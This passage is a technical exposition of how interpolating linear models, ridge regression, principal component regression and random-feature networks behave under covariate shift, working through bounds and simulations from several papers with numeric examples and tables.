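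The curves also cross once below p = n, where the model cannot interpolate. In ordinary least squares, noise causes the same error in every direction once each coefficient error is scaled by the source variance. The shift doubles this error in ten directions and cuts it by 90% in the other p − 10, so the two effects balance near p = 21. As p grows, the same shift is therefore harmful, then helpful, then harmful again.

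Even with the last change, extra dimensions can still help the target. In the simulation, past the peak at p = n, the excess risk fell as the dimension grew, on the source and on both targets. In the table, the target variance for α = 2 and β = 0.1 also falls, from 0.37σ² to 0.34σ². The source variance falls much further because less of it comes from the major directions.

### Error relative to the signal

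Whether a shift is beneficial also depends on whether error is measured in absolute terms or relative to the signal. Multiplying the major variances by 0.1 makes mistakes in the major coefficients add less to the error, but if the signal lies in those directions, it also removes nine tenths of the variation that the model is supposed to predict. At R_k = 1,000, the shift with α = 0.1 and β = 2 lowers the variance from 0.23σ² to 0.14σ², but the error grows sixfold relative to the variance of the signal.

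Dividing the target variance by α gives

σ² [k/n + (β/α) n/R_k],

which measures the error against a signal confined to the major directions. By this standard a shift helps whenever β is smaller than α, in either regime, and the crossover disappears. The classification of Mallinar and colleagues is the right one for someone who pays for absolute squared error. Someone who wants to know whether the predictions are still informative should look at β/α instead.

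### How large a shift the interpolator tolerates

The variance on the target vanishes as n grows if α grows more slowly than n/k and β grows more slowly than R_k/n. In the example with a million minor directions, n/k is 100 and R_k/n is 1,000. At β = 1,000, the fitted noise already adds as much error as the label noise.

Doubling n to 2,000 raises the first limit to 200 but lowers the second to 500, so more training data makes stronger major directions less harmful and stronger minor ones more harmful. Both limits apply to averages, so individual directions can exceed them. A single major direction adds only ασ²/n to the variance, so its own factor can approach n before the added variance is comparable to the label noise.

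Only the limit on β depends on R_k, and Mallinar and colleagues conclude from it that more overparameterization makes the interpolator more robust to such shifts. This is correct for shifts that multiply the existing variances, but not for shifts of a fixed absolute size. Suppose the example had ten million minor directions of variance 0.000001 instead of a million of variance 0.00001, with the same total variance. The limit on β rises tenfold, to 10,000. But a target with variance 1 in every direction now corresponds to β = 1,000,000 instead of 100,000, and the fitted noise still adds 100σ² to the error. The same holds for measurement noise of a given strength in every coordinate.

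### The two assumptions

If the training inputs are Gaussian, the variance formula still holds when the target covariance is rotated relative to the source, with μ_i now meaning the target's variance along source axis i. Reversing the sign of the inputs' coordinate along one source axis leaves their distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the noise error in that coefficient and no other. The noise errors in different coefficients are therefore uncorrelated on average, so the off-diagonal entries of the target covariance drop out of the expected variance.

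The distinction between helpful and harmful shifts does not hold if one compares sorted eigenvalues. A target could have the same eigenvalues as the source while its ten strong directions coincide with ten of the source's minor ones. The two spectra would look identical, but any signal the fit missed in those directions would contribute heavily to the target error.

Rotation can change the bias drastically, because errors from missed signal need not cancel. For example, suppose 10,000 minor directions each carry a true coefficient of 0.01, and the fit misses almost all of each one. If the target gains one unit of variance along the direction that weights them all equally, the variance along each axis rises by only 0.0001. Adding up the effects axis by axis predicts an extra bias of 0.0001, but the actual increase is about 1, because the small errors have the same sign and add up. Tang and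 colleagues, who treat the setting of Mallinar and colleagues as a special case, drop the assumption that the shift involves no rotation. Mallinar and colleagues found that their predictions held up on image data that violate this assumption.

Requiring coordinates to be independent is stronger than requiring them to be uncorrelated, and real inputs often aren't independent in this sense. In photographs, contrast can scale a whole image up or down. A simple model multiplies each Gaussian input vector by its own random factor s, with the mean of s² equal to 1. This leaves the covariance unchanged, so the coordinates stay uncorrelated. But an input with a small s has a short minor part, and fitting its label noise takes larger coefficients. When the built-in penalty is small, the random scaling multiplies both the major and minor terms of the variance by about the average of 1/s².

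If s² is 0.2 for half the samples and 1.8 for the other half, the average of 1/s² is 2.8. The variance nearly triples on both source and target, and the crossover barely moves. But if s can be arbitrarily close to zero, the average can be infinite. Some training inputs are then almost zero, and the interpolator needs very large coefficients to fit their labels. No formula based only on the two covariances can capture this, because the covariances are the same for every distribution of s with the same mean square.

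## Test covariances of any shape, and where principal component regression does better

Real shifts often change the axes of the data as well as the variances along them, because quantities that varied separately in training may vary together in use. Tang and colleagues bound the target error of ridge regression, including the minimum-norm interpolator, for a target covariance of any shape. The target inputs need only finite second moments. They can have heavy tails, and their mean can differ from zero. (A shifted mean counts as extra variance in its direction, since Σ_T is defined as E[xxᵀ].)

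The conditions on the source are stricter. The training inputs, rescaled to unit variance, must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's in every direction, but their coordinates need not be independent. The theorem also keeps Tsigler and Bartlett's eigenvalue condition, where L is the largest allowed ratio between the eigenvalues of X_{−k}X_{−k}ᵀ + nτI. The bounds grow at most like L². In the earlier example of images with random contrast, where s² is either 0.2 or 1.8, L is about 9 and the theory still applies. If s can be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed L works without a ridge penalty.

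### Three matrices

Write both covariances in the source's axes and cut each into blocks. Σ_{S,k} and Σ_{T,k} cover the k major directions, and Σ_{S,−k} and Σ_{T,−k} cover the minor ones. The source blocks are diagonal, but the target blocks need not be. The bounds use three matrices:

T = Σ_{S,k}^(−1/2) Σ_{T,k} Σ_{S,k}^(−1/2),  U = Σ_{S,−k} Σ_{T,−k},  V = Σ_{S,−k}².

T is the target covariance of the major directions after rescaling each to unit source variance. Its trace is the sum of the ratios μ_i/λ_i of target to source variance along the major axes. Its norm ‖T‖, the largest eigenvalue, is the largest such ratio in any direction of the major space, including directions between the axes.

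U and V matter only through tr(U)/tr(V), which is the sum of λ_iμ_i over the minor directions divided by the sum of λ_i². When all the minor source variances are equal, this ratio is the target's total minor variance divided by the source's.

A rotation can change T even if the target has the same eigenvalues as the source. For example, with two major directions whose source variances are 1 and 0.1, T has trace 2 and norm 1 when there is no shift. If the target's axes turn by 45 degrees, its variance along each source axis becomes 0.55, so the trace rises to 0.55 + 5.5 = 6.05 and the norm to about 5.9. The variance of the fit triples because the rotation moves test inputs toward the direction that the training data determine less accurately.

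The bounds don't include correlations between the target's major and minor directions. These correlations can at most double the sum of the errors from the two parts, and the unspecified constant in the bounds absorbs this factor.

### The bounds, term by term

With high probability, and up to a constant, the variance is at most

σ² [ tr(T)/n + (n/R_k) · tr(U)/tr(V) ].

The first term replaces k/n, and the second scales n/R_k by how much the target varies in the minor directions. With a ridge penalty, nτ + s_k again replaces s_k, here in both r_k and R_k. If source and target have the same axes, the expression is the same as the variance bound of Mallinar and colleagues.

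For the bias, Tang and colleagues start from B, the bound without a shift, which combines shrinkage of the major coefficients with signal lost in the minor directions. Their bound on the target is a constant times

B · [ ‖T‖ + (n/r_k) · ‖Σ_{T,−k}‖/‖Σ_{S,−k}‖ ].

The term ‖T‖ accounts for errors in the major coefficients. The other term arises mainly because the minor coefficients must fit whatever the shrunken major coefficients leave unexplained. This second term simplifies to the largest target variance in any minor direction, divided by the total penalty τ + s_k/n.

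The running example has 1,000 samples, ten major directions of variance 1 and a million minor directions of variance 0.00001, so the penalty is 0.01. For the target with variance 1 in every direction, the bracket is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101. With one major coefficient of 1, B is 0.0001, and the bound is about 0.01. This agrees with the direct estimate in the previous section, where the bias bounds of Mallinar and colleagues left a wide gap.

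The bracket stays close to ‖T‖ until the target variance in some minor direction reaches about 0.01, a thousand times the source variance in that direction. Tang and colleagues conclude that overparameterization makes the bias more robust, because the tolerated ratio is r_k/n. As with the variance term, this conclusion applies to shifts that multiply the minor variances, but not to shifts of a fixed absolute size.

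### A missing term for signal in the minor directions

The bias bound as stated is too small when the fit misses signal in the minor directions and the target varies strongly along that signal. In an earlier example, 10,000 minor directions each have a coefficient of 0.01, and the target gains one unit of variance along the direction that weights them equally. The missed signal then adds about 1 to the error, but it adds only 0.00001 to B, which becomes about 0.001 in the bound after multiplying by 101.

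The proof does contain the missing term,

β_{−k}ᵀ Σ_{T,−k} β_{−k},

where β_{−k} holds the true minor coefficients. But its last step absorbs the term into a factor that doesn't cover it. Adding the term back repairs the bound. If all the signal lies in the major directions, the term is zero and the conclusions about robust bias hold as stated.

### Why only the source needs many minor directions

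Benign overfitting requires the source's minor variance to be spread over far more directions than there are samples, but the target's need not be. Suppose all ten units of the target's minor variance in the running example lay in a single minor direction. Then tr(U)/tr(V) would still be 1, and the noise stored in the minor directions would still add about 0.001σ² to the error. If the source's ten units were instead spread over only 2,000 directions of variance 0.005 each, R_k would fall from a million to 2,000, and n/R_k would rise from 0.001 to 0.5.

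The asymmetry arises because the source spectrum alone determines how thinly the fit spreads the noise. Once the noise is spread over a million directions of similar variance, an independently drawn test input picks up little of it, whatever the shape of the target covariance.

The independence matters because, in the running example, the noise part of the fitted coefficients has a squared length of about 100σ², so one unit of test variance in exactly that direction would add about 100σ² to the error. One unit along a minor direction fixed in advance would add 0.0001σ². Someone who picks test inputs after seeing the trained model can exploit this difference, which is why Hao and Zhang found benign overfitting harmful for adversarial robustness.

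The bias bound depends on the target's largest minor variance, so it increases when the minor variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With all ten units in one direction, the bracket is about 10/0.01 = 1,000, and the bound for a single major coefficient of 1 is 0.1. This is very pessimistic for Gaussian training inputs. The part of the labels left unexplained by shrinkage acts like noise of variance 0.0001, and noise stored in the minor directions adds only 0.001 times its variance to the error on this target, or 0.0000001. The bound is much larger because it also covers the case where the target direction is aligned with the fitted coefficients.

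### Sample sizes and two special cases

The theorem requires n to lie between a lower threshold and r_k. The upper limit ensures that there are enough minor directions. When all the major variances equal 1, the lower threshold is a constant times the larger of

(k + ln(1/δ)) · (k‖Σ_{T,k}‖/tr(T))²  and  L(nτ + s_k) · k‖Σ_{T,k}‖/tr(T),

where δ sets the probability that the bounds fail. The ratio k‖Σ_{T,k}‖/tr(T) is 1 if the target varies equally in all major directions and k if it varies in only one. The required sample size therefore grows between k and k³. The other quantity keeps the penalty from swamping the major directions.

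Unequal major variances greatly raise the threshold. The first quantity gains a factor of λ_1⁶/λ_k⁸, so when the major variances range from 1 to 0.1, the theorem requires about a hundred million times as many samples as when they are equal, even without shift. The error bounds contain no term this sensitive to the variances, so the condition probably reflects the proof more than the behavior of ridge regression.

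If the source and target are the same, then tr(T) = k, ‖T‖ = 1 and tr(U) = tr(V). The remaining bias factor is n/r_k, which is below 1, and the theorem reduces to the bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett. If there are no minor directions, the variance is at most a constant times σ²tr(T)/n, and the bias vanishes as τ goes to zero.

The low-dimensional rate tr(T)/n agrees with earlier work by Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They study maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. For linear regression with Gaussian noise this is ordinary least squares. Using source data alone, it has a target error of at most order

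tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target, which measure how precisely typical inputs from each determine the parameters. In linear regression they are proportional to Σ_S and Σ_T.

Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. So if the model is correctly specified and n is large enough for its dimension, knowing the target distribution in advance doesn't help much. The result doesn't require the ratio of target to source density to be bounded, so inputs that are very rare in training may be common in the target. If the model is misspecified, plain maximum likelihood is no longer optimal.

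### Interpolation under small shifts: a simulation

The bounds give an error of order 1/n for interpolation if the number of major directions stays fixed, R_k grows at least like n², and s_k grows no faster than √n. The signal must also lie mostly in the major directions, and the three shift factors (‖T‖, tr(U)/tr(V) and the extra bias factor) must stay bounded. The running example fits this pattern, since R_k is n² and s_k = 10 is below √n = √1,000 ≈ 32.

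Tang and colleagues simulated such a design with k = 10, Gaussian inputs and noise variance 0.1. The major directions have variance 1 and share a signal of squared length 1. The n² minor directions have variance n^(−1.5) and carry no signal. For each n, they drew random target blocks and rescaled them to set the size of the shift. They first held tr(U)/tr(V) at 1 and set ‖T‖ to 5, 25 or 100, then held ‖T‖ at 1 and varied tr(U)/tr(V) over the same values. Each point averages ten runs with 1,000 test samples each.

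On logarithmic axes, the interpolator's excess risk fell with a slope near −1 in every case, as predicted. Larger shifts of either kind raised the error without changing the slope.

The source covariance changes with n, so the curves do not show the effect of giving one model more data. Holding tr(U)/tr(V) fixed makes the target's minor variances shrink as n grows. At n = 1,000, a ratio of 100 means that the target's minor variances average only about 0.003. The simulation also puts no signal in the minor directions, so it can't reveal the missing bias term.

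### A source on which every ridge penalty converges slowly

If the target has variance 1 in every direction, tr(U)/tr(V) is very large and the interpolator fails, as shown earlier. A ridge penalty reduces the stored noise, but it also shrinks the signal. Tang and colleagues construct a source for which no penalty removes enough noise while keeping enough signal. The source has k major directions of variance 1, which carry all the signal, and about √n minor directions of variance about 1/√n. Any other directions have no variance in training.

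This source varies in fewer dimensions than there are samples, so a linear model cannot fit arbitrary noisy labels exactly. As τ goes to zero, ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares on the directions in which the source varies. The example therefore shows a weakness of ridge regression, not of an interpolator.

For a small penalty that is still above the minor variances, shrinkage contributes about τ²‖β‖² to the error, and the noise in the minor coefficients contributes about σ²s_k/(nτ²). The product of these two errors is ‖β‖²σ²s_k/n, whatever the value of τ. Reducing one therefore increases the other, and their sum cannot fall below

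2‖β‖σ√(s_k/n).

Here s_k stays constant, so the floor is of order 1/√n. More precisely, the theorem gives a floor of order min(‖β‖², σ²)/√n for every positive penalty.

The table shows the trade-off for n = 10,000, with ten major directions, 100 minor directions of variance 0.01, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.1.

| Penalty τ | Error from shrinkage | Error from noise | Total as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | stays constant |
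| n^(−1/2) = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | stays constant |
| n^(−1/4) = 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.0009 | falls like 1/√n |
| 1 | 0.25 | below 0.0001 | stays constant |

Moving from the source to the isotropic target slows the best rate from n^(−3/4) to n^(−1/2), which is only part of the gap Tang and colleagues describe between a rate of 1/n and the 1/√n floor. Ridge regression reaches the 1/n rate at τ = n^(−1/2) if the target has no variance in the minor directions. The source has a little variance in those directions, and the same calculation gives it a best rate of n^(−3/4).

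The calculation depends on the total minor variance rather than the number of minor directions, so a similar conflict arises when the model can interpolate. The built-in penalty s_k/n then adds to τ. In the running example with ‖β‖² = σ² = 1, the best ridge penalty lowers the error on the isotropic target from about 100 to about 0.15, but a method that ignores the minor directions can do better.

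### Principal component regression

Principal component regression (PCR) finds the directions in which the training inputs vary most and fits the labels using those directions alone. Tang and colleagues analyse a version that splits 2n training samples into two halves:

1. Compute the covariance of the inputs in one half and keep its k leading eigenvectors.
2. Project the inputs in the other half onto these eigenvectors and regress their labels on the k projections by ordinary least squares.

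The resulting coefficient vector is zero in every direction orthogonal to the chosen eigenvectors. PCR therefore doesn't interpolate, and most of the label noise stays in the training residuals. If the eigenvectors matched the major directions exactly, the coefficient vector would contain no label noise in the minor directions, so test variance there would add no error from that noise.

In practice the match is imperfect. Let Δ be the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true major subspaces. When the signal lies entirely in the major directions and Δ is small enough, the excess risk is at most a constant times

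σ² tr(T)/n + ‖β‖² (λ_1/λ_k)² ‖Σ_T‖ Δ².

The first term is the variance of a regression on k known directions. The second comes from tilting the fitted signal slightly into the minor directions. It depends on the largest target variance rather than the total, so a million minor directions of variance 1 are no worse than one. Tang and colleagues bound the tilt by

Δ ≤ constant · λ_1/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}) · √((r_0 + ln(1/δ))/n),

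where r_0 is the total source variance divided by λ_1.

In the source constructed to make ridge regression perform poorly, r_0 and the gap λ_k − λ_{k+1} are of constant order, so Δ² and PCR's total error are both of order 1/n, even on the isotropic target. In the running example, with 1,000 samples in each half and ‖β‖² = σ² = 1, the regression noise and the tilt each add about 0.01. PCR's total error is therefore about 0.02, compared with about 0.15 for ridge regression with the best penalty and 100 for the interpolator, both trained on 1,000 samples.

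To test the comparison, Tang and colleagues used the source from the table at a range of sample sizes. They again set k = 10 and the noise variance to 0.1, and averaged over ten runs. On logarithmic axes, PCR's error fell with a slope of −0.99, close to the predicted −1. The best of the four ridge penalties they tried, τ = n^(−1/4), gave a slope of −0.48, close to the predicted −0.5. For some of the other penalties, the error stayed above a positive constant.

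### What PCR needs

PCR needs a clear gap between the major and minor variances. If λ_k and λ_{k+1} are close, the leading eigenvectors of the sample can mix major and minor directions. The total source variance must also be small relative to nλ_1, or the many weak directions together will tilt the estimated subspace. PCR does not need a large number of minor directions, because it does not use them to absorb noise.

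PCR works well only if the signal lies mainly in the major directions. Otherwise, its error bound gains the term β_{−k}ᵀΣ_{T,−k}β_{−k}, the error from minor-direction signal that the interpolator also misses. PCR therefore protects against shifts toward directions where the interpolator stores noise, but not against a concentrated shift toward a direction whose signal the model never learned.

The analysis also assumes that k is known, and choosing it too large can add a lot of error. Suppose someone keeps eleven components in the running example. The eleventh eigenvector lies almost entirely in the minor space, where the second half of the data has variance of about 0.00001, so the noise in its coefficient is about σ²/(1,000 × 0.00001) = 100σ². On the isotropic target, this component adds as much error as all the noise stored by the interpolator. Using the same 1,000 samples for both steps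 would reduce the added error to about 0.1σ², because the eleventh eigenvector is chosen to have unusually high variance in that sample. But the argument by Tang and colleagues relies on the split, which makes the eigenvectors independent of the data in the regression.

### What any estimator can achieve

PCR's success is compatible with the optimality of maximum likelihood. In the source constructed to make ridge regression fail, ordinary least squares has a constant error of order σ² on the isotropic target, while PCR's error falls like 1/n. The lower bound of Ge and colleagues covers a neighbourhood of coefficient vectors, including ones with signal in the minor directions, and PCR does better because it assumes there is no such signal. The dimension of this source also grows with n, whereas the guarantees for maximum likelihood hold only above a sample size that depends on the dimension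 and on how weak the weakest direction is.

A more general lower bound comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*. It applies to every estimator, every pair of source and target covariances and every sample size. The only restriction on the true coefficients is that they lie in a given ellipsoid, which can encode the belief that some directions carry little signal. If the ellipsoid is the unit ball and the covariances share their axes, the bound implies that the worst-case excess risk of any estimator is at least

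Σ_i μ_i / (1/f_i + nλ_i/σ²)

for any positive numbers f_i that sum to at most 1/π². Each f_i acts as the prior variance of one coefficient. The fraction without μ_i is the uncertainty that remains after n samples, and μ_i weights it by the target variance.

For the running example with σ² = 1 and the isotropic target, spreading the f_i evenly over the million minor directions gives a lower bound of about 1/π², or 0.1. So without an assumption about where the signal lies, no estimator can guarantee an error below about 0.1. For comparison, always predicting zero has an error of at most 1. A narrow ellipsoid that confines the signal to the ten major directions reduces the lower bound to about 0.005 for 2,000 samples, and PCR's error of 0.02 is about four times this. So most of the difference between the two bounds reflects prior knowledge about the signal rather than better use of the data.

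Liu and colleagues match their lower bound with an estimator that applies a linear transformation to the best estimator for the source. A convex optimisation finds the transformation from the two covariances and the ellipsoid. The estimator requires both covariances, which could be estimated from large amounts of unlabelled data in moderate dimensions. In the running example, 1,000 inputs are far too few to estimate a general covariance matrix in a million dimensions. PCR requires only the ten leading directions and no information about the target.

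For nonparametric regression, which doesn't assume a linear relation, *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves upper bounds for any source–target pair. Its lower bounds cover classes of pairs rather than individual pairs.

None of these results gives the general lower bound for ridge regression that Tang and colleagues left open. A bound on the best possible estimator limits how well ridge regression can do, but does not show how badly it does on a particular target. For the interpolator with Gaussian training inputs, what is missing is mainly a lower bound on the bias, since the variance bounds of Mallinar and colleagues already extend to rotated targets.

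## Random features: the exact test error under covariate shift

The error bounds so far hold only up to constants. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derive the exact limit of the target error for a simple two-layer network. According to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), only two earlier articles, including this one, study how ridge regression with random features performs outside its training distribution.

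### A network with a random first layer

The network has N hidden units. Unit j computes g(w_jᵀx/√d), where g is the activation function and w_j is a vector of independent standard Gaussian weights. Training fits only the output layer, by ridge regression on the N hidden values, called features. If N exceeds n and the penalty is zero, the result is the minimum-norm interpolator in feature space.

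Source and target inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariances Σ_S and Σ_T. The labels are y = βᵀx/√d + ε, where the entries of β are independent standard Gaussians, so every direction of β is equally likely. The sample size n, dimension d and width N all go to infinity with φ = d/n and h = N/n fixed, while the largest input variances stay bounded.

This setting excludes some of the earlier examples. Ten major directions among a million become a vanishing share and drop out of the limit. Benign overfitting in the linear model requires the signal to lie mainly in a few strong directions, which this setting also rules out. But rotated targets are less harmful here, because the true coefficients have random signs and the errors from missed signal cancel on average.

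### Why the network learns only a linear function

Ridge regression on the features depends on the training inputs only through an n × n matrix. The entry for inputs x and x′ is the average product of their features. In a wide network, this entry is a smooth function of xᵀx′/d and can be expanded in powers of xᵀx′/d.

For two different inputs, xᵀx′/d is of order 1/√d. The linear terms of the expansion are therefore small, but across n inputs they form a matrix whose eigenvalues do not vanish. The quadratic terms are of order 1/d. Apart from a constant common to all entries, which does not affect the limit, they are too small to matter. When an input is paired with itself, xᵀx/d is close to the average input variance s = tr(Σ_S)/d, and every power counts. The matrix is therefore approximately

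ρ XXᵀ/d + (η − ρs) I.

Here z is Gaussian with variance s, and g is the activation. The constant ρ = (E[z g(z)]/s)² is the squared slope of the best linear approximation to g, and η is the variance of g(z). The linear part of a feature contributes ρs to its variance η, and the nonlinear part contributes the remaining η − ρs.

Only the linear part relates one input to another, so the network can learn only a linear function. A quadratic function of d variables has about d²/2 coefficients, which is too many to learn from a sample whose size grows only in proportion to d. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that a wide class of nonlinear true relations gives the same limits as linear ones.

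At finite width, their proof replaces each feature with a linear function of the input plus independent Gaussian noise of variance η − ρs. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) discusses this replacement as the Gaussian equivalence conjecture. It has limits:

- With many more samples than dimensions, the network can learn more than a linear function. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) derives the error when sample size and width grow as powers of the dimension.
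- *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that the replacement can fail when the growth is quadratic.
- Even in the proportional regime, nonlinear learning is possible if a few input directions have very large variance and correlate with the labels, according to *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features under Spiked Covariance* (2024). Bounded variances and an isotropic signal exclude that case here.

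### The activation as a ridge penalty

Suppose the explicit ridge penalty adds γ to the diagonal of the matrix. Dividing everything by ρ leaves

XXᵀ/d + (γ/ρ + ω) I,  with ω = η/ρ − s.

This is the matrix of linear ridge regression with penalty γ_eff = γ/ρ + ω, which corresponds to τ = φγ_eff in the convention of the earlier sections. When source and target inputs have the same average variance, an infinitely wide network therefore has the same error as linear ridge regression with this penalty, and the activation's nonlinearity contributes the term ω.

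For the ReLU activation, g(z) = max(z, 0), at s = 1:

- E[z g(z)] = 1/2, so ρ = 0.25.
- η = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.
- ω = 0.341/0.25 − 1 = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36.

The parameter ω is zero for a linear activation and positive for any nonlinear one. The nonlinearity acts as a ridge penalty, as weak directions do in the linear model. The nonlinear parts of the features are almost orthogonal across inputs, so the output layer can use them to fit the noise in each label separately. The network then fits every training label exactly, while the linear function it learns is as smooth as a ridge estimate.

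### Overlap coefficients

To describe a shift, Tripuraneni and colleagues take the source axes v_i, with variances λ_i, and compute

μ_i = v_iᵀ Σ_T v_i,

the target's variance along each source axis. They call these numbers overlap coefficients. The limiting error depends on the two covariances only through the joint spectral distribution, which is the distribution of the pair (λ_i, μ_i) for an axis i chosen at random. From here on, E[·] averages over this distribution.

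Ordinary least squares with more samples than dimensions gives the simplest example. Its excess risk on the target tends to

σ² · φ/(1 − φ) · E[μ/λ].

The factor φ/(1 − φ) is the familiar variance without a shift, and E[μ/λ] is the average ratio of target to source variance.

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate their results with a family of two-eigenvalue covariances. For α > 1, a fraction 1/(1 + α) of the directions have source variance α and the rest have 1/α, so the average is 1. A direction with source variance λ has target variance proportional to λ^θ, rescaled so that the average is again 1. The exponent θ is called the shift power, and θ = 1 means no shift. With α = 2, a third of the directions have source variance 2 and two thirds have 0.5. The errors below are for φ = 0.5, where the factor φ/(1 − φ) is 1.

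| Shift power θ | Target variance, strong directions | Target variance, weak directions | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67σ² |
| 1 (no shift) | 2 | 0.5 | 1σ² |
| 0 (isotropic) | 1 | 1 | 1.5σ² |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83σ² |

The most extreme shift in this family at most doubles the error, because a target with all its variance in the weak directions has E[μ/λ] = 1/0.5 = 2. In this least-squares setting, no direction has near-zero source variance, so a shift cannot expose errors like those in the earlier example with a million weak directions.

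### Harder and easier shifts

The table suggests that a shift is harder when it moves test variance from strong source directions to weak ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take two targets with overlap coefficients μ and μ′ for the same source. The second is harder than the first if

- the ratio μ′/μ never increases as λ increases, and
- the average of μ′ is at least the average of μ.

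(If several directions share the same λ, one first averages their overlap coefficients.) Within the two-eigenvalue family, a lower θ always means a harder shift.

This is only a partial order, so some pairs of shifts are not comparable. The ratio may rise over one range of λ and fall over another, or the two conditions may conflict, as in the simulation by Mallinar and colleagues that doubled the major variances and cut the minor ones to a tenth. That target favours the strong directions but has a larger total variance, so under this order it is neither harder nor easier than no shift.

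Such pairs need not have a fixed ranking. In an example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the source variances are 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, each shared by an equal number of directions. Across the same groups of directions, one target has variances 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24, and another has 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. Which target has the larger error depends on the network's width and activation. A model that has learned little does worse on the first target, because it has less variance in the directions with high source variance, which are the only ones the model has begun to learn. Once a model has learned most directions well, it does worse on the second target, which has most of its variance in the directions with the lowest source variance.

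For a target that is not comparable with the source, Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the target error between two multiples of the source error, if the scales are equal and the label noise is small. These bounds can be loose. For the second target above, the error could be anywhere from 0.86 to 15 times the source error under these bounds.

### Computing the error

The main theorem gives the bias and variance for any width and penalty. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, a shorter paper by Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, assumes that source and target inputs have the same average variance, and the version below does too. Tripuraneni and colleagues write the result in terms of φ/κ, but using κ shows the connection with the linear theory.

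1. Collect the inputs: φ, h, γ, σ², the joint spectral distribution, and the constants ρ and ω of the activation.

2. Solve for two numbers, κ and q. The fit learns a fraction f = λ/(λ + κ) of the signal along a direction with source variance λ, as in the approximation of Imanov and colleagues. The number q is the share of the sample's n degrees of freedom that the fit uses. It equals 1 for an interpolator. With A_S = E[λ(1 − f)], the equations are

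   κ = φ(ω + A_S)/q  and  (1 − q)(h − q) = hφγ/(ρκ).

Both f and A_S depend on κ, so in practice one starts from a guess and iterates. Exactly one solution has q ≤ 1 and q ≤ h.

3. Compute three more averages:

   B_S = E[λ(1 − f)²],  A_T = E[μ(1 − f)],  B_T = E[μ(1 − f)²].

4. The bias on the target is B_T, the unlearned signal weighted by the target variances.

5. The variance is

[ (φ/κ)(ω + B_S)(σ² + A_S)(ω + A_T) + (h − q)(σ² + B_S)(A_T − B_T) + (1 − q)(A_S − B_S)(ω + B_T) ] / [ (1 + h − 2q)(ω + B_S) + hγ/ρ ].

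The source data alone determine κ, q, A_S and B_S. With equal scales, the target enters only through A_T and B_T.

"Variance" is broader here than in the linear sections: it includes the effects of random training inputs and random first-layer weights as well as label noise. For example, a linear interpolator with isotropic inputs and φ = 2 misses half the signal. The earlier convention counts all of this as bias, but here a quarter of the signal's variance counts as bias and another quarter as variance, because the missed half depends on which inputs were sampled.

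### Infinite width and zero penalty

As the width goes to infinity, κ solves κ = φ(γ_eff + A_S) and the excess risk becomes

B_T + (A_T − B_T)(σ² + B_S)/(γ_eff + B_S).

If the explicit penalty is zero and N exceeds n, then q = 1 and the network interpolates. Its excess risk is the infinite-width expression with γ_eff = ω, plus

(σ² + A_S)(ω + A_T) / [(h − 1)(ω + A_S)].

This extra variance comes from the random first layer. It is infinite at N = n, the double-descent peak, and falls as the network widens.

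With fewer features than samples and no penalty, q = h and κ = φ(ω + A_S)/h. The excess risk is then

B_T + (A_S − B_S)(ω + B_T)/(ω + B_S) + [h/(1 − h)] · (σ² + A_S)(ω + A_T)/(ω + A_S).

The next table gives values of the infinite-width formula for an unpenalized ReLU network on the α = 2 family, with φ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.1. The fixed point is κ ≈ 0.28, so the network learns 88% of the signal in the strong directions and 64% in the weak ones.

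| Shift power θ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0 (isotropic) | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.162 | 0.150 |
| −1 | 0.118 | 0.080 | 0.198 | 0.183 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 on each of these targets. The network does slightly worse than least squares because its built-in penalty of 0.36 is too large for such low noise. Each shift changes the error by almost the same proportion for both methods. At N = 2n with no shift, the random first layer would add another 0.30 to the error. Tripuraneni and colleagues simulated the same family with 512 input dimensions and a very small explicit penalty, and their results agreed closely with the theory across widths and shifts.

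### Noise that an input shift cannot reach

The interpolating network stores label noise much as the linear model does, but an isotropic target distribution multiplies the network's error by only 1.5 in the table, compared with almost 10,000 in the earlier linear example.

When n is much larger than d, the random-feature network stores the noise mostly in the nonlinear parts of the features rather than in weak input directions. The variance of these parts, η − ρs, depends on the inputs only through their average variance s. A shift that leaves s unchanged therefore cannot enlarge the nonlinear parts, although it can rearrange the linear ones.

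The limit of many samples per dimension makes this explicit. As φ becomes small, κ goes to zero, and the excess risk of the interpolating network is approximately

σ² ( φ E[μ/λ] + 1/(h − 1) ).

This has the same form as the linear variance k/n + n/R_k, with the d linear directions as the major ones and roughly N nonlinear directions as the minor ones. The shift multiplies only the first term. With 100 samples per input dimension and 100 features per sample, the α = 2 network fits every noisy label, and its excess risk on the isotropic target is about 0.015σ² + 0.010σ². Overfitting is therefore benign on both the source and the target if, after the proportional limit, φ goes to zero and h goes to infinity while E[μ/λ] stays bounded.

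This protection depends on high-dimensional Gaussian inputs, for which the nonlinear parts behave like independent noise. It may not hold for a network that has learned nonlinear structure, because a change in the inputs could also change the features that carry the signal.

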